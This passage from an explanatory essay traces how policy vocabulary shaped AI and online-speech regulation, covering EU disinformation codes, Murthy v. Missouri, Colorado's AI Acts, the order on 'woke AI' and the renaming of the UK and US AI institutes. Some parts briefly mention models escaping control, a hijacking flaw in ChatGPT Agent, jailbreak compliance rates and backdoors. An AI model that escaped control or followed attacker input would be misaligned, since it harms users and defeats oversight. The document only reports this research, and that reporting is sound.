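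"Malinformation" is true information spread in order to harm someone. An engineer who leaks a genuine inspection report on a dam because she wants its manager sacked is spreading malinformation, but the people who live below the dam would still want to read the report. A policy that aimed to reduce misinformation, disinformation and malinformation alike would hide it from them. Critics find malinformation the easiest part of this three-part scheme to attack.

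### Europe's disinformation code

The European Union used the term "disinformation" in a voluntary code, the Code of Practice on Disinformation, which Facebook, Google, Twitter and others signed in 2018. A stronger version followed in June 2022, with 34 signatories and 44 commitments. The commitments included cutting off advertising money for disinformation, working with fact-checkers, giving researchers access to data, and acting against malicious deepfakes. Twitter left the code in May 2023, after Elon Musk bought the company.

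The Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include harm to public debate, elections and public health. The European Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. The word "disinformation" appears in the Act's recitals but not in its articles.

In February 2025 the Commission and national regulators endorsed the voluntary code as a code of conduct under the Act, a change that took effect in July. Signing is still voluntary, but auditors check whether signatories keep their promises, and regulators can treat compliance as evidence that a platform is reducing its risks. Companies can decline individual commitments. Google told the Commission in January 2025 that it would not add fact-checks to its search results or YouTube videos.

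If the fake dam video spread in Europe, a regulator could therefore ask what the platform had done about foreseeable panic without having to decide whether the man meant harm. The word "disinformation" helped organise the code, but the enforceable duty does not depend on it. The Commission did not need to rule on whether any post was true when it issued its first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, because the case concerned misleading verification badges, an inadequate archive of advertisements and researchers' access to data.

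### A board with an unfortunate name

In April 2022 the US Department of Homeland Security announced a Disinformation Governance Board, led by the researcher Nina Jankowicz. Republicans and many commentators compared it to the Ministry of Truth in George Orwell's *1984*. The department replied that the board was an internal working group with no power over what Americans could say, but suspended it after three weeks. An advisory council then found no need for the board, though it still supported the department's work against disinformation, and the department closed the board in August.

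The board's title contributed to its failure because "disinformation governance" suggests a body that rules on truth, which was not the board's job. But the department had also explained the board badly, and opponents attacked Jankowicz personally, so a duller title might only have delayed the dispute. In 2023, British ministers gave the Counter Disinformation Unit a duller title, the National Security Online Information Team. Civil-liberties campaigners, who had complained that the unit monitored journalists and politicians, kept objecting.

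### "Information integrity" at the UN and NIST

"Information integrity" names something to protect instead of a kind of speech to reduce. A policy brief from the UN secretary-general in June 2023 defined it as the accuracy, consistency and reliability of information. The UN's Global Principles for Information Integrity, published a year later, cover public trust, commercial incentives, users' control over what they see, independent media, and transparency. These goals can justify supporting local newspapers as easily as removing posts. But the 2023 brief named misinformation, disinformation and hate speech as the threats to information integrity, so a critic can fairly argue that the new phrase keeps the old categories.

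NIST's 2024 profile of generative AI, AI 600-1, lists "information integrity" as one of twelve risks. The category covers tools that make it easier to produce content that blurs fact with opinion or fiction, or to run large-scale disinformation and misinformation campaigns. The man with the weather page would fall under this category, while a chatbot that invented the cracked dam by itself would fall under "confabulation". The profile suggests measures such as tracking where content came from.

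### The case that the words lead to censorship

Critics argue that somebody has to decide what is false, and that official opinion changes. In February 2021 Facebook began removing posts that claimed COVID-19 was man-made. It dropped the rule less than four months later, in May, as the possibility of a laboratory leak gained serious attention.

The critics' other main argument concerns government pressure. In August 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote to a congressional committee that senior Biden administration officials had repeatedly pressed the company to remove some COVID-19 content, including humour and satire. He called the pressure wrong but said the decisions had been Meta's own. Labels such as "misinformation" make such pressure easier to defend, because officials appear to be protecting health when they ask for the removal of "misinformation" but not when they ask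 for the removal of criticism.

Missouri, Louisiana and several social media users sued the government in 2022. According to the Louisiana Attorney General's *Victory for free speech in Louisiana!*, the case uncovered more than 20,000 pages of documents about a censorship campaign. Judge Terry Doughty issued a broad order in 2023 restricting officials' contact with platforms. An appeals court narrowed the order but agreed that officials had probably violated the First Amendment.

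### What Murthy v. Missouri decided

On 26 June 2024 the Supreme Court reversed that order by six votes to three, according to SCOTUSblog's *Murthy v. Missouri*. The ruling concerned standing, which requires people who sue to show that the defendant caused their injury and that a court order would help. Justice Amy Coney Barrett found no "concrete link" between the officials' conduct and the restrictions on the plaintiffs' posts, according to Howe's *Justices side with Biden over government’s influence on social media content moderation*. Platforms had their own reasons to moderate content and had often used their own judgment. The plaintiff with the strongest case, the Louisiana activist Jill Hines, could barely connect past restrictions to officials and could not show that further restrictions were likely.

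The majority did not decide whether Biden administration officials had coerced the platforms. It did write that many of Doughty's factual findings "unfortunately appear to be clearly erroneous", which weakened the plaintiffs' account. The underlying rule was not in doubt, since a month earlier, in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo*, all nine justices had agreed that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing speech.

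Justice Samuel Alito, writing for the three dissenters, thought that Hines had shown enough. In a passage quoted by the National Constitution Center, he wrote that the White House's campaign to influence Facebook had "all the hallmarks of coercion". As the dissent suggests, the majority's test may be hardest to meet when pressure is broadest, because an official who presses a company to tighten its rules in general leaves little evidence connecting that pressure with any one deleted post.

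### The settlements and the researchers' reply

After Trump returned to office, the Justice Department stopped defending the case and settled it in March 2026. The *Consent Decree*, from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana, bars the Surgeon General, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the cybersecurity agency CISA from threatening five named platforms with punishment to make them suppress protected speech. The ban lasts ten years and covers only the plaintiffs' own posts. Officials may still tell a platform that a post is wrong, as long as they don't threaten the platform. If they break the rules, the court can order them to retract a statement and declare it void, but the decree allows no other penalty.

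Both sides also agreed that speech keeps its constitutional protection even if officials, journalists or academics call it misinformation, disinformation or malinformation. This is an unusually direct statement that a name doesn't determine how the law classifies speech. It didn't change the law, because the Supreme Court had ruled in 2012 that the First Amendment has no general exception for false statements.

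DiResta (2026) argues in *What the Murthy v. Missouri and Daily Wire Consent Decrees Do—and Don’t—Establish* that supporters have presented a negotiated settlement as a verdict. The decree expressly admits nothing, and the government had a political reason to accept its opponents' story. The Missouri Attorney General's press release, *Missouri Leads In First Amendment Victory*, welcomed an end to the Biden administration's "censorship regime" and presented the decree as an acknowledgement that the administration had censored posts. DiResta points out that the passage presented as an acknowledgement only repeats the plaintiffs' allegations, two of which concern events before Biden took office.

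DiResta managed research at the Stanford Internet Observatory, which critics accused of helping officials to censor, and so is not a neutral observer. But the text of the decree supports DiResta's reading. The argument is a weaker answer to the wider complaint, because the lack of a ruling against the Biden administration doesn't show that its officials behaved properly.

Other researchers have replied to the charge that platforms singled out conservatives. Mohsen Mosleh and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that Twitter had suspended accounts that used pro-Trump hashtags far more often than accounts that used pro-Biden ones. The pro-Trump accounts had also shared many more links to low-quality news sites, even when all-Republican panels rated the sites. A politically neutral rule could therefore have produced the imbalance in suspensions. The study can't show that Twitter's rule was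 neutral, or that a site's quality rating is a fair measure of what any one person posted.

### The order, the grants and the NIST framework

On his first day back in office, Trump signed *Executive Order 14149*, "Restoring Freedom of Speech and Ending Federal Censorship" (White House, 2025). It accuses the previous government of infringing free speech "under the guise of combatting" misinformation, disinformation and malinformation, which are Wardle and Derakhshan's three categories. *Trump Signs Executive Order on Speech and Censorship* (Jurecic, 2025) reports that the order forbids agencies from using federal resources to restrict speech unconstitutionally and directs the attorney general to investigate the government's conduct over the previous four years.

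The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American university research, applied the same three words to its grants. On 18 April 2025 it announced that it would no longer support work against misinformation, disinformation or malinformation that could be used to infringe on Americans' protected speech. It cancelled about 400 awards in the first round and more than 1,400 by mid-May. Most of the cancelled awards concerned diversity, equity and inclusion or science education. *The New York Times* counted scores of cancelled grants on online falsehoods.

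The foundation did not publish how it chose which awards to cancel. Staff had screened grants against keyword lists earlier in the year, according to press reports. Many of the first awards cancelled were in a database that Senator Ted Cruz's staff had compiled in a similar way. The foundation told researchers by form letter that their work no longer matched its priorities. In June 2025 a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, ordered agencies to restore grants to University of California researchers, partly because such letters gave no specific reasons.

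One cancelled project, at the Rochester Institute of Technology, aimed to build a tool to detect AI-made videos and photographs. Other cancelled grants, according to the *Times*, dealt with ways to evade censors in China. Officials who wanted to end censorship had little reason to stop that research. Their decision is easier to explain if they selected grants by vocabulary or broad category without checking what each project would do.

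In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to revise its AI Risk Management Framework "to eliminate references to misinformation", as well as those to climate change and to diversity, equity and inclusion. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, saw no reason to weaken the framework by deleting real risks. In a statement quoted in Andrews's *White House unveils AI Action Plan*, he also warned the government against acting as a "Ministry of AI Truth". Republicans had used the same comparison against the Disinformation Governance Board three years earlier.

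The revision has been slow. In March 2026, NIST (2026) presented the deletion as one of its tasks and listed the revised framework as future work. In August, NIST's *Executive Summary* still carried a notice that a revised version was "in progress". *Super intelligence* (2017), the agency's topic page on AI under its new heading, listed the framework under its old name after an update on 30 September. NIST had not released a revision by early December.

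Deleting "misinformation" from the framework may change little when the revision appears. The framework's executive summary uses the word only in the notice about removing it. The word has a clearer function in the AI 600-1 profile, where it helps describe the risk to information integrity, but the instruction names only the framework. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* still listed the profile in 2026. NIST could replace "misinformation campaigns" in the profile with "deceptive synthetic content" and keep every suggested safeguard.

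Deleting those safeguards as well would matter more, even though NIST's guidance is voluntary. Texas's AI law of 2025, for example, offers a defence to companies that substantially comply with the most recent version of the generative AI profile. A company relying on that defence would have to do less if NIST shortened the profile, although the law's prohibitions have little connection to false news.

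### What platforms changed

Meta announced in January 2025 that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States, and it did so that April. Zuckerberg said the fact-checkers were too politically biased. Meta replaced them with Community Notes, a system borrowed from X in which users write corrections and a note appears only if people who usually disagree rate it as helpful. The fact-checking continued outside the United States.

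If the man's dam video reached France, a fact-checker could rate it false, and Meta would then show it to fewer people. In Texas, users would have to write a note and agree on it, and under the arrangement Meta announced, the note would not reduce the video's reach. Notes can work well on rumours that spread slowly, but residents deciding whether to leave home may need a correction within the hour.

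YouTube told a congressional committee in September 2025 that creators it had banned under its COVID-19 and election misinformation rules, which it had already withdrawn, could apply to return. TikTok kept its fact-checkers and added its own version of user notes.

Meta, YouTube and TikTok all kept rules on labelling realistic synthetic media. Meta had changed its label from "Made with AI" to "AI info" in July 2024 because photographers complained that the first version appeared on real pictures they had only retouched.

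### What stopped and what went on

Some AI-related work ended, including the Rochester detection project, but NIST's work on synthetic media continued. The agency's March 2026 slides describe Guardians of Forensic Evidence, a programme that tests deepfake detection tools so that courts can rely on them. The same Action Plan that ordered the deletion asked NIST to consider turning the programme into a formal guideline. NIST's AI centre also tests Chinese models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points", and has published results for one developer under the heading "DeepSeek Models Advance CCP Narratives". Ten years ago, researchers would probably have called such tests disinformation research.

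So names such as "forensic evidence" and "narratives" may have helped protect the work that continues under them. But that work also differs in substance from what critics object to, which is officials judging what Americans say. Forensic tools check whether a file is authentic, and tests of Chinese models concern a foreign government.

A second settlement, from April 2026, makes the same distinction. The Daily Wire and The Federalist, two conservative news sites, had sued the State Department for funding and promoting companies that rated them unreliable. The *Consent Decree* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas bars the department until 2036 from funding or promoting fact-checking tools intended for use against Americans' protected speech. Its definition of "fact checking" includes tools that discredit a statement for lacking context, but excludes Community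 Notes and tools that only confirm the authenticity or provenance of information.

The department could therefore fund a tool that identifies the dam video as synthetic. It could not fund a tool intended to warn Americans, by flagging missing context, that a neighbour's genuine photograph of a crack is ten years old and shows another dam. It could probably fund a tool that only traced where the photograph came from. This distinction protects research on deepfakes but leaves out the common and easy tactic of posting a real picture with a false caption.

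A new name did not save the State Department's work against foreign propaganda. The Global Engagement Center, which did that work, lost its funding from Congress in late 2024. Officials moved its remaining staff into a new office named after "foreign information manipulation and interference", a term that EU diplomats use. Neither office's name contained "misinformation" or "disinformation". Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, closed the new office in April 2025 and accused it of censoring Americans. Opponents had objected to what they believed the office did, so renaming it did not satisfy them.

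The word had more influence on the research grants, because officials who screen thousands of awards in a few weeks can't read each one closely. A project described as "media forensics" would probably have had a better chance than the same project described as "countering misinformation". Researchers who want federal money have good reason to change their vocabulary, so later counts of projects on "misinformation" may fall further than the work itself.

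## "Algorithmic discrimination" and "woke AI"

The White House's instruction to delete diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) from NIST's framework is part of a dispute over the word "bias", which two camps use for different harms. Civil rights lawyers call a hiring tool biased if it rejects women or Black applicants at a higher rate without a good reason. The Trump administration calls a chatbot biased if its answers favour one side in politics. A chatbot could give balanced answers about abortion and still rank men's CVs above women's. Colorado passed a law against the first kind of bias, which it called "algorithmic discrimination", in 2024, and Trump issued an order against "woke AI" the following year.

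### What Colorado's AI Act covered

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), known as the Colorado AI Act, defined algorithmic discrimination as any condition in which the use of an AI system "results in an unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavours people because of a protected characteristic, such as race, sex, age or disability. Differential treatment means deciding on the basis of the characteristic itself, for example by rejecting people because they are women. Differential impact, which lawyers usually call disparate impact, occurs when a criterion applied to everyone excludes one group more than another, whether or not anyone intended it.

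The word "unlawful" meant companies had to look to existing civil rights law to find out which impacts counted. Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* (2024), an earlier draft, covered any system that "materially increases the risk of" unlawful treatment or impact, so a tool could have counted as discriminatory before it had rejected anyone. The final definition excluded companies' tests of their own systems for discrimination, as well as systems used solely for "expanding an applicant, customer, or participant pool" to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination.

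The Act applied to "high-risk" systems, meaning those that were a substantial factor in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing, health care or education. Developers and deployers (the companies that use a system) had to take reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. Several specific duties supported that general one:

- Developers had to tell their customers about the training data, the system's known limitations and how they had tested it for discrimination. If they learned that it had probably caused discrimination, they had 90 days to tell the state's attorney general.
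- Deployers had to run a risk management programme, assess each system's impact at least once a year, and report any discrimination they found within 90 days, as HR Dive noted.
- Deployers also had to notify people before using a system to help decide about them. Anyone who received an adverse decision could learn the main reasons, correct wrong data and appeal, with human review where feasible.

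### Why the Act never took effect

Governor Jared Polis signed the Act in May 2024 with reservations and urged legislators to "significantly improve" it before it took effect, according to Workforce Bulletin's *Colorado's Historic SB 24-205 Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with AI*. Legislators postponed its start from February to 30 June 2026. In CBS News' *Colorado lawmakers pass new AI Act after years-long battle*, Lisa Frizell, the Republican leader in the state senate, said the Act had driven some technology companies away.

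On 9 April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block Colorado's AI Act. It argued that the term "algorithmic discrimination" was unconstitutionally vague, according to CFO Dive. The Justice Department joined the suit on 24 April, its first intervention against a state AI law (Axios, *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026). Three days later a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). Attorney General Phil Weiser also confirmed that he would not enforce the Act that summer, according to *Colorado's AI Landscape* by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler.

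On 14 May Polis signed a replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026). It doesn't use the term "algorithmic discrimination" and regulates "automated decision-making technology" that materially influences important decisions. It also drops the duty to assess impact, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). Deployers must still give notice and must explain an adverse outcome within 30 days. The person affected can correct wrong data and ask for review by someone trained and authorised to overrule the system, "to the extent commercially reasonable".

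The replacement Act leaves discrimination to older laws but makes them easier to use against AI companies. Developers and deployers can both be liable under Colorado's anti-discrimination statutes, in proportion to their fault, and a contract generally can't shift the cost of one company's own violation to the other. Companies therefore have a financial reason to test for disparate impact, but the Act doesn't require them to test for it or report it.

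The effect of the name is hard to isolate in Colorado because legislators removed the name and the duties together. If vagueness had been the only problem, they could have defined the term more precisely. Polis and the industry had objected to the burden on companies since 2024, before Trump returned to office, so that burden explains the repeal better than either the old name or the campaign against "woke AI".

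The new Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Weiser must adopt rules by then. The state's Department of Law published an interim draft on 6 October. According to Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, the department promised to concentrate enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw replied that the promise is not binding and asked for at least twelve months after the final rules. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, and two allies asked for stronger rules. In late November, Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, still expected the Act to take effect in January, on the same day as California's rules on automated decisions.

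### The order against "woke AI"

President Trump signed the order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), on 23 July 2025. It describes DEI as a destructive ideology that puts preferred outcomes ahead of truth. In AI, according to the order, DEI includes distorting facts about race or sex, manipulating how models represent race or sex, and building in concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Its main example is an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders. Google had paused its Gemini chatbot's generation of pictures of people in February 2024 over similar failures.

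The order governs what federal agencies buy, not what companies may sell to anyone else. Agencies may buy only language models that follow two principles:

- Truth-seeking requires truthful answers to factual questions, with an acknowledgement of uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- Ideological neutrality means that a model must not slant its answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers may not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgements unless the user prompts them or can readily see them.

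Vendors can meet the neutrality principle by disclosing such judgements, for instance by sharing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any user's question. In practice, the order is therefore stricter about undisclosed slant than disclosed slant.

Russell Vought, the White House budget director, issued the purchasing guidance on 11 December 2025. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) repeats the two principles but leaves out the words "such as DEI". *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (Axios, 2025) reports that "woke" appears only where the memo cites the order's title. Officials used the popular name to announce the policy but wrote the contract terms in neutral language.

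Every agency buying a language model must now ask the vendor for an acceptable use policy, summary documents about the model (usually "model cards" or "system cards"), guidance for users, and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. Agencies that want more assurance can also ask for:

- the system prompt and the kinds of output that filters block;
- the results and methods of the vendor's own bias tests, such as pairs of prompts on political topics;
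- details of any training done outside the United States;
- changes made to comply with the rules of any government other than the federal one.

A vendor that refuses to correct a violation can lose the contract, and the order makes it pay for removing the model. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. In May, the Department of Energy issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter on implementing the memo. The memo expires after two years unless the budget director extends it. Hickok (2026) objected on the legal site Lawfare that the memo lets vendors evaluate themselves and scrutinizes existing contracts weakly. Colorado's 2024 Act had a similar weakness, since deployers could do their own impact assessments.

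### One hiring tool under three rules

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for jobs as warehouse supervisors. The employer's AI tool sends 50 of the men and 30 of the women to interview.

A disparate-impact rule starts with those rates. The women's rate is 0.6 times the men's. Federal guidelines from 1978 generally treat a ratio below four-fifths (0.8) as evidence of adverse impact, so the tool would have had to pass at least 40 women to meet that threshold. Courts also consider whether chance could explain the gap. If sex made no difference, the standard deviation of the gap would be about 7 percentage points, so a 20-point gap is nearly three standard deviations, which is usually enough to make a court suspicious. If ten of 20 men and six of 20 women had passed, the ratio would still be 0.6, but the gap would be only 1.3 standard deviations, which chance could easily produce.

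The employer can still win by showing that its criterion is job-related and necessary for the business. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against a power company that required a high school diploma and passing test scores for jobs people could do well without them. Suppose the tool marks applicants down for employment gaps, which more of the women have because they were raising children. If gaps don't predict who will be a good supervisor, the employer has to drop the criterion. If the tool instead checks for a licence that the job requires by law, the difference between 30% and 50% may be legal. Even then, the applicants can win if they identify an equally good method that excludes fewer women.

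A rule against intentional discrimination prohibits the employer or the developer from treating applicants differently because of their sex. The ratio of 0.6 is at most circumstantial evidence of such treatment. An employer that chose the criterion for another reason doesn't break the rule, even if it knew that the criterion would exclude more women. But it would break the rule if it lowered the pass mark for women to let ten more through. Since 1991, federal employment law has expressly banned different pass marks for different sexes or races.

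The ideological-neutrality rule wouldn't involve the selection rates, and it would apply only if a federal agency bought a tool based on a language model. Reviewers would look for hidden instructions, and one to favour women would violate the principle. An instruction to guard against "unconscious bias" towards people with career breaks is a harder case, because the order lists unconscious bias among the DEI concepts it objects to. The vendor's safest course would be to disclose the instruction. A tool that marked down career breaks without any ideological instruction would pass.

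| | Disparate impact | Intentional discrimination | Ideological neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 men and 30 women pass | Employer must justify the criterion | Legal unless sex was a reason | Irrelevant |
| Employer drops a criterion that doesn't predict performance | Solves the problem | Legal if the criterion is useless for everyone | Allowed |
| Employer lowers the pass mark for women | Closes the gap | Illegal | Violation if an ideological judgement is hidden |

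Federal employment law prohibits both intentional discrimination and unjustified disparate impact, where a neutral practice disproportionately excludes a protected group. In April 2025, Trump ordered agencies to give the lowest priority to enforcing the rule on disparate impact, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission closed pending complaints that relied on it alone. Rejected applicants can still sue, but they have to discover the disparity themselves. Colorado's 2024 Act would have required employers to look for it. Under the 2026 Act, a woman can learn that her career break counted against her, but if the hiring tool passed 30% of women and 50% of men, nobody has to tell her.

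### Whether Colorado's ban could force false results

The December 2025 order on state AI laws, published in the Federal Register (2025), argued that Colorado's law "may even force AI models to produce false results" to avoid a differential impact on protected groups. It set up a task force to sue states and told the commerce secretary to identify laws that make models "alter their truthful outputs". It also told the Federal Trade Commission to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides such laws. In effect, the order treated adjustments to prevent discrimination as possible consumer deception. Weiser said Colorado would challenge the order in court, according to KUNC's *Trump cites Colorado in new executive order* (2025).

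The argument is strongest when a prediction is accurate and the groups really differ. Suppose a lender's model correctly predicts that 5% of one group and 10% of another will fail to repay. If the lender has to approve both groups at the same rate, it must misstate some applicants' risk, apply different cut-offs or ignore useful information.

Civil rights lawyers usually reply that the law on disparate impact doesn't demand equal rates. Colorado's Act covered only *unlawful* impacts, and existing law lets a company keep a criterion it can justify. They also dispute that lower scores are accurate. If a tool rejects a woman because of a career break and she would have been a good supervisor, its prediction was wrong, and dropping that criterion makes the tool more accurate. Developers often train hiring tools on past decisions, so the tools may predict whom managers used to choose instead of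 who would do the job well.

This is a good answer to the claim that the Act required false results, but not to the weaker claim that it would have encouraged some. Proving that a criterion is necessary takes experts and money. A lender that had to report suspected discrimination within 90 days might have dropped an accurate predictor instead of paying to defend it. Nobody can measure how often that would have happened, because the Act never took effect.

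In court, the Justice Department made a different argument, based on the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. It objected that the Act made companies prevent unintentional disparate impact while exempting discrimination meant to advance "diversity" (Justice Department, 2026). *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026) summarises the claim as one about both compelling and allowing discrimination. The claim that the Act compels discrimination depends on how a company responds to a disparity, since dropping a useless criterion treats every applicant alike but adjusting results by race or sex does not.

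The department described the exemption as a carve-out for "discriminatory algorithms", but the text was narrower. It covered widening the pool of applicants, not choosing among them. A system that showed a job advertisement only to women to widen the pool could still have been exempt from the Colorado Act, although it might have broken other laws. The 2026 Act has no such exemption.

The federal purchasing rules also put pressure on companies that comply with state law. A vendor that adjusted its model for Colorado or the European Union may have to tell a federal agency, because Vought's list includes changes made for other governments. The memo doesn't penalise such changes, but a vendor could reasonably fear that an agency would see them as evidence of ideology.

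### The tests that each name produced

Tests for discrimination come from employment law. New York City has enforced a law on automated hiring tools since July 2023. Employers that use one must have an independent auditor examine it each year and must publish its selection rates and impact ratios by sex and race. The law sets no minimum ratio, so the warehouse employer would have to publish its ratio of 0.60 but could keep using the tool. Employers also decide whether the law covers their software. Researchers led by Lucas Wright checked 391 employers in the law's first months and found that only 18 had published an audit.

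In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic published a test for political slant with 1,350 pairs of prompts. A pair might ask for one essay defending a policy and another attacking it, and a grader model then checks whether the tested model answered both requests equally thoroughly and willingly. OpenAI had published its own test the month before. The order probably gave companies a reason to publish these tests, but academics were already giving ChatGPT political questionnaires by early 2023.

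Paired prompts can also conflict with the truth-seeking principle. A model that argued equally well for and against the safety of a vaccine would look even-handed even if the evidence overwhelmingly favoured one side. Neither kind of test detects the harm that concerns the other camp. The warehouse tool could pass every political test, and a chatbot that refused to criticise one party would have no selection rates to audit.

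### What became of federal work on bias

NIST once did some of the best-known measurements of bias between groups. In 2019 it tested 189 face recognition algorithms and found that many falsely matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times more often than white faces. In 2022 it published a guide that separated statistical bias from the biases of people and institutions.

The EEOC removed its guidance on applying the four-fifths rule to hiring software in January 2025. Britain's AI institute dropped bias from its remit in February. In March, NIST's AI institute sent its research partners a revised agreement that, according to *Wired*, no longer mentioned "AI fairness" and asked for work on reducing "ideological bias". Federal officials still want evidence about bias, as Vought's memo shows, but they now ask mainly about viewpoints and ask vendors to do the measuring.

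Colorado's 2024 Act measured a deployer's risk programme partly against the "latest version" of a framework from NIST, a federal agency. Removing references to DEI from that framework could therefore have changed what Colorado expected of companies without a vote by the state legislature. The 2026 Act doesn't mention NIST.

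## "Safety", "security" and "Super Intelligence": renaming by government order

NIST's AI institute was still called the US AI Safety Institute when it sent its partners that revised agreement in March 2025. Within three months the Commerce Department had renamed it without the word "safety", as Britain had already done with its own institute. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop writing "artificial intelligence" altogether. Campaigners who want people to say "image-based sexual abuse" have to win over legislators, judges and journalists, but a government can rename its own offices and documents in a day. That makes it fairly easy to compare what officials did before and after, although governments usually change something else in the same week.

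### Britain replaces "safety" with "security"

Engineers usually use "safety" to mean protection against accidents and "security" to mean protection against people who intend harm. A level crossing is unsafe if its signal is faulty, and insecure if a stranger can switch the signal off. AI raises both problems, since a criminal could use a model to plan a cyberattack, and a model could start acting against its developers' wishes without anyone intending it.

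Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023. The founding paper defined AI safety broadly, as preventing and reducing harms from AI, whether deliberate or accidental. It gave the institute four things to test: capabilities that could help with weapons or hacking, effects on society (including bias), weaknesses in a model's safeguards, and loss of human control. The institute was not a regulator and relied on developers for access to their models.

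Peter Kyle, the UK technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. In its announcement, the government listed the risks as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and created a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry. It also said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Yet Kyle promised that the institute's work would not change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said security had been its focus from the start.

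Both men were nearly right, because bias had been a small part of the work. In an early account of its methods, the institute described a chatbot that suggested different careers to the same teenager depending on whether the parents were well off. Its main publications of 2024 dealt with hacking, chemistry and biology, safeguards, and models that act on their own. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, still objected to removing bias from the remit, because biased software can harm people even when no criminal is involved.

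After the renaming, the institute kept its research on loss of control. This work fits the word "security" least, because a model that escapes control is closer to an accident than to an attack. The institute's research agenda of May 2025 still covered autonomous systems, ways of controlling them and alignment (getting a model to pursue the aims its developers intend), and in July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for alignment research. It also helped to run an experiment with nearly 77,000 people on how well chatbots change political opinions, a subject that fits "effects on society" better than "security".

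There was similar continuity in staffing. Hogarth remained chair, Geoffrey Irving remained chief scientist, and the institute kept recruiting technical staff. Adam Beaumont, who became interim director later in 2025, came from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. His background fits the new name, but the institute could also have hired from GCHQ under the old one, since it tests models for hacking ability.

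Foreign policy explains the change better than any new view of the risks does. Three days before Kyle's announcement, the US vice-president, JD Vance, mocked "hand-wringing about safety" at a summit in Paris. Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the summit's declaration. British ministers wanted good relations with the new administration. Dropping bias removed a subject that American officials disliked, and the new title made this easy to notice.

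### From the US AI Safety Institute to CAISI

On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The institute's stated tasks changed more than in Britain.

| | US AI Safety Institute, 2024 | CAISI, from June 2025 |
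|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Advance the science of AI safety, to protect national security, public safety and individual rights | Help industry test and improve commercial AI, and look for national security risks |
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements with developers | Voluntary agreements with developers |
| Main risks tested | Cyberattacks, biology, weak safeguards | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, hidden backdoors in foreign systems |
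| First detailed model reports | Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, with Britain | Models from the Chinese company DeepSeek |
| Work abroad | Set up a network of AI safety institutes | Guard against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology |

OpenAI and Anthropic had signed their agreements in August 2024, and testing continued under the new name. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two previously unknown weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a version of the chatbot that can operate a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with another technique could take over the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. The old institute would have been glad to publicise this finding, which could be called either safety or security.

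The DeepSeek report is a clearer departure. In an ordinary safety test, CAISI found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common way to bypass safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. But CAISI also compared the models' prices and ran its tests for Communist Party narratives, both of which serve the new task of assessing foreign competitors.

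The new tasks do not follow from the words "standards" and "innovation", which are vague enough to cover almost anything NIST does. The administration had announced its opposition to regulation and its wish to beat China months earlier, so the new name and the new tasks both came from the same policy. The timing of changes at the institute's consortium of more than 200 companies, universities and other groups supports this. According to *Wired*, the agreement that NIST sent members in March 2025 had already dropped "AI safety" from the skills it expected of them, along with work on tracing where content came from and labelling synthetic media. The consortium kept "Safety" in its title for another fourteen months, until May 2026.

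Some of the testing has since gone to other agencies. Heise's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* describes a June 2026 order that set up a voluntary framework for developers. The National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the Treasury are to develop a secret benchmark, which the NSA will use to decide whether a new model counts as a frontier model. Giving that job to an intelligence agency probably affects how governments handle AI risk more than the name of a centre at NIST does.

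In December 2025 the international network of AI safety institutes also dropped "safety" from its name, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name does not use "security" either.

### The order on "Super Intelligence"

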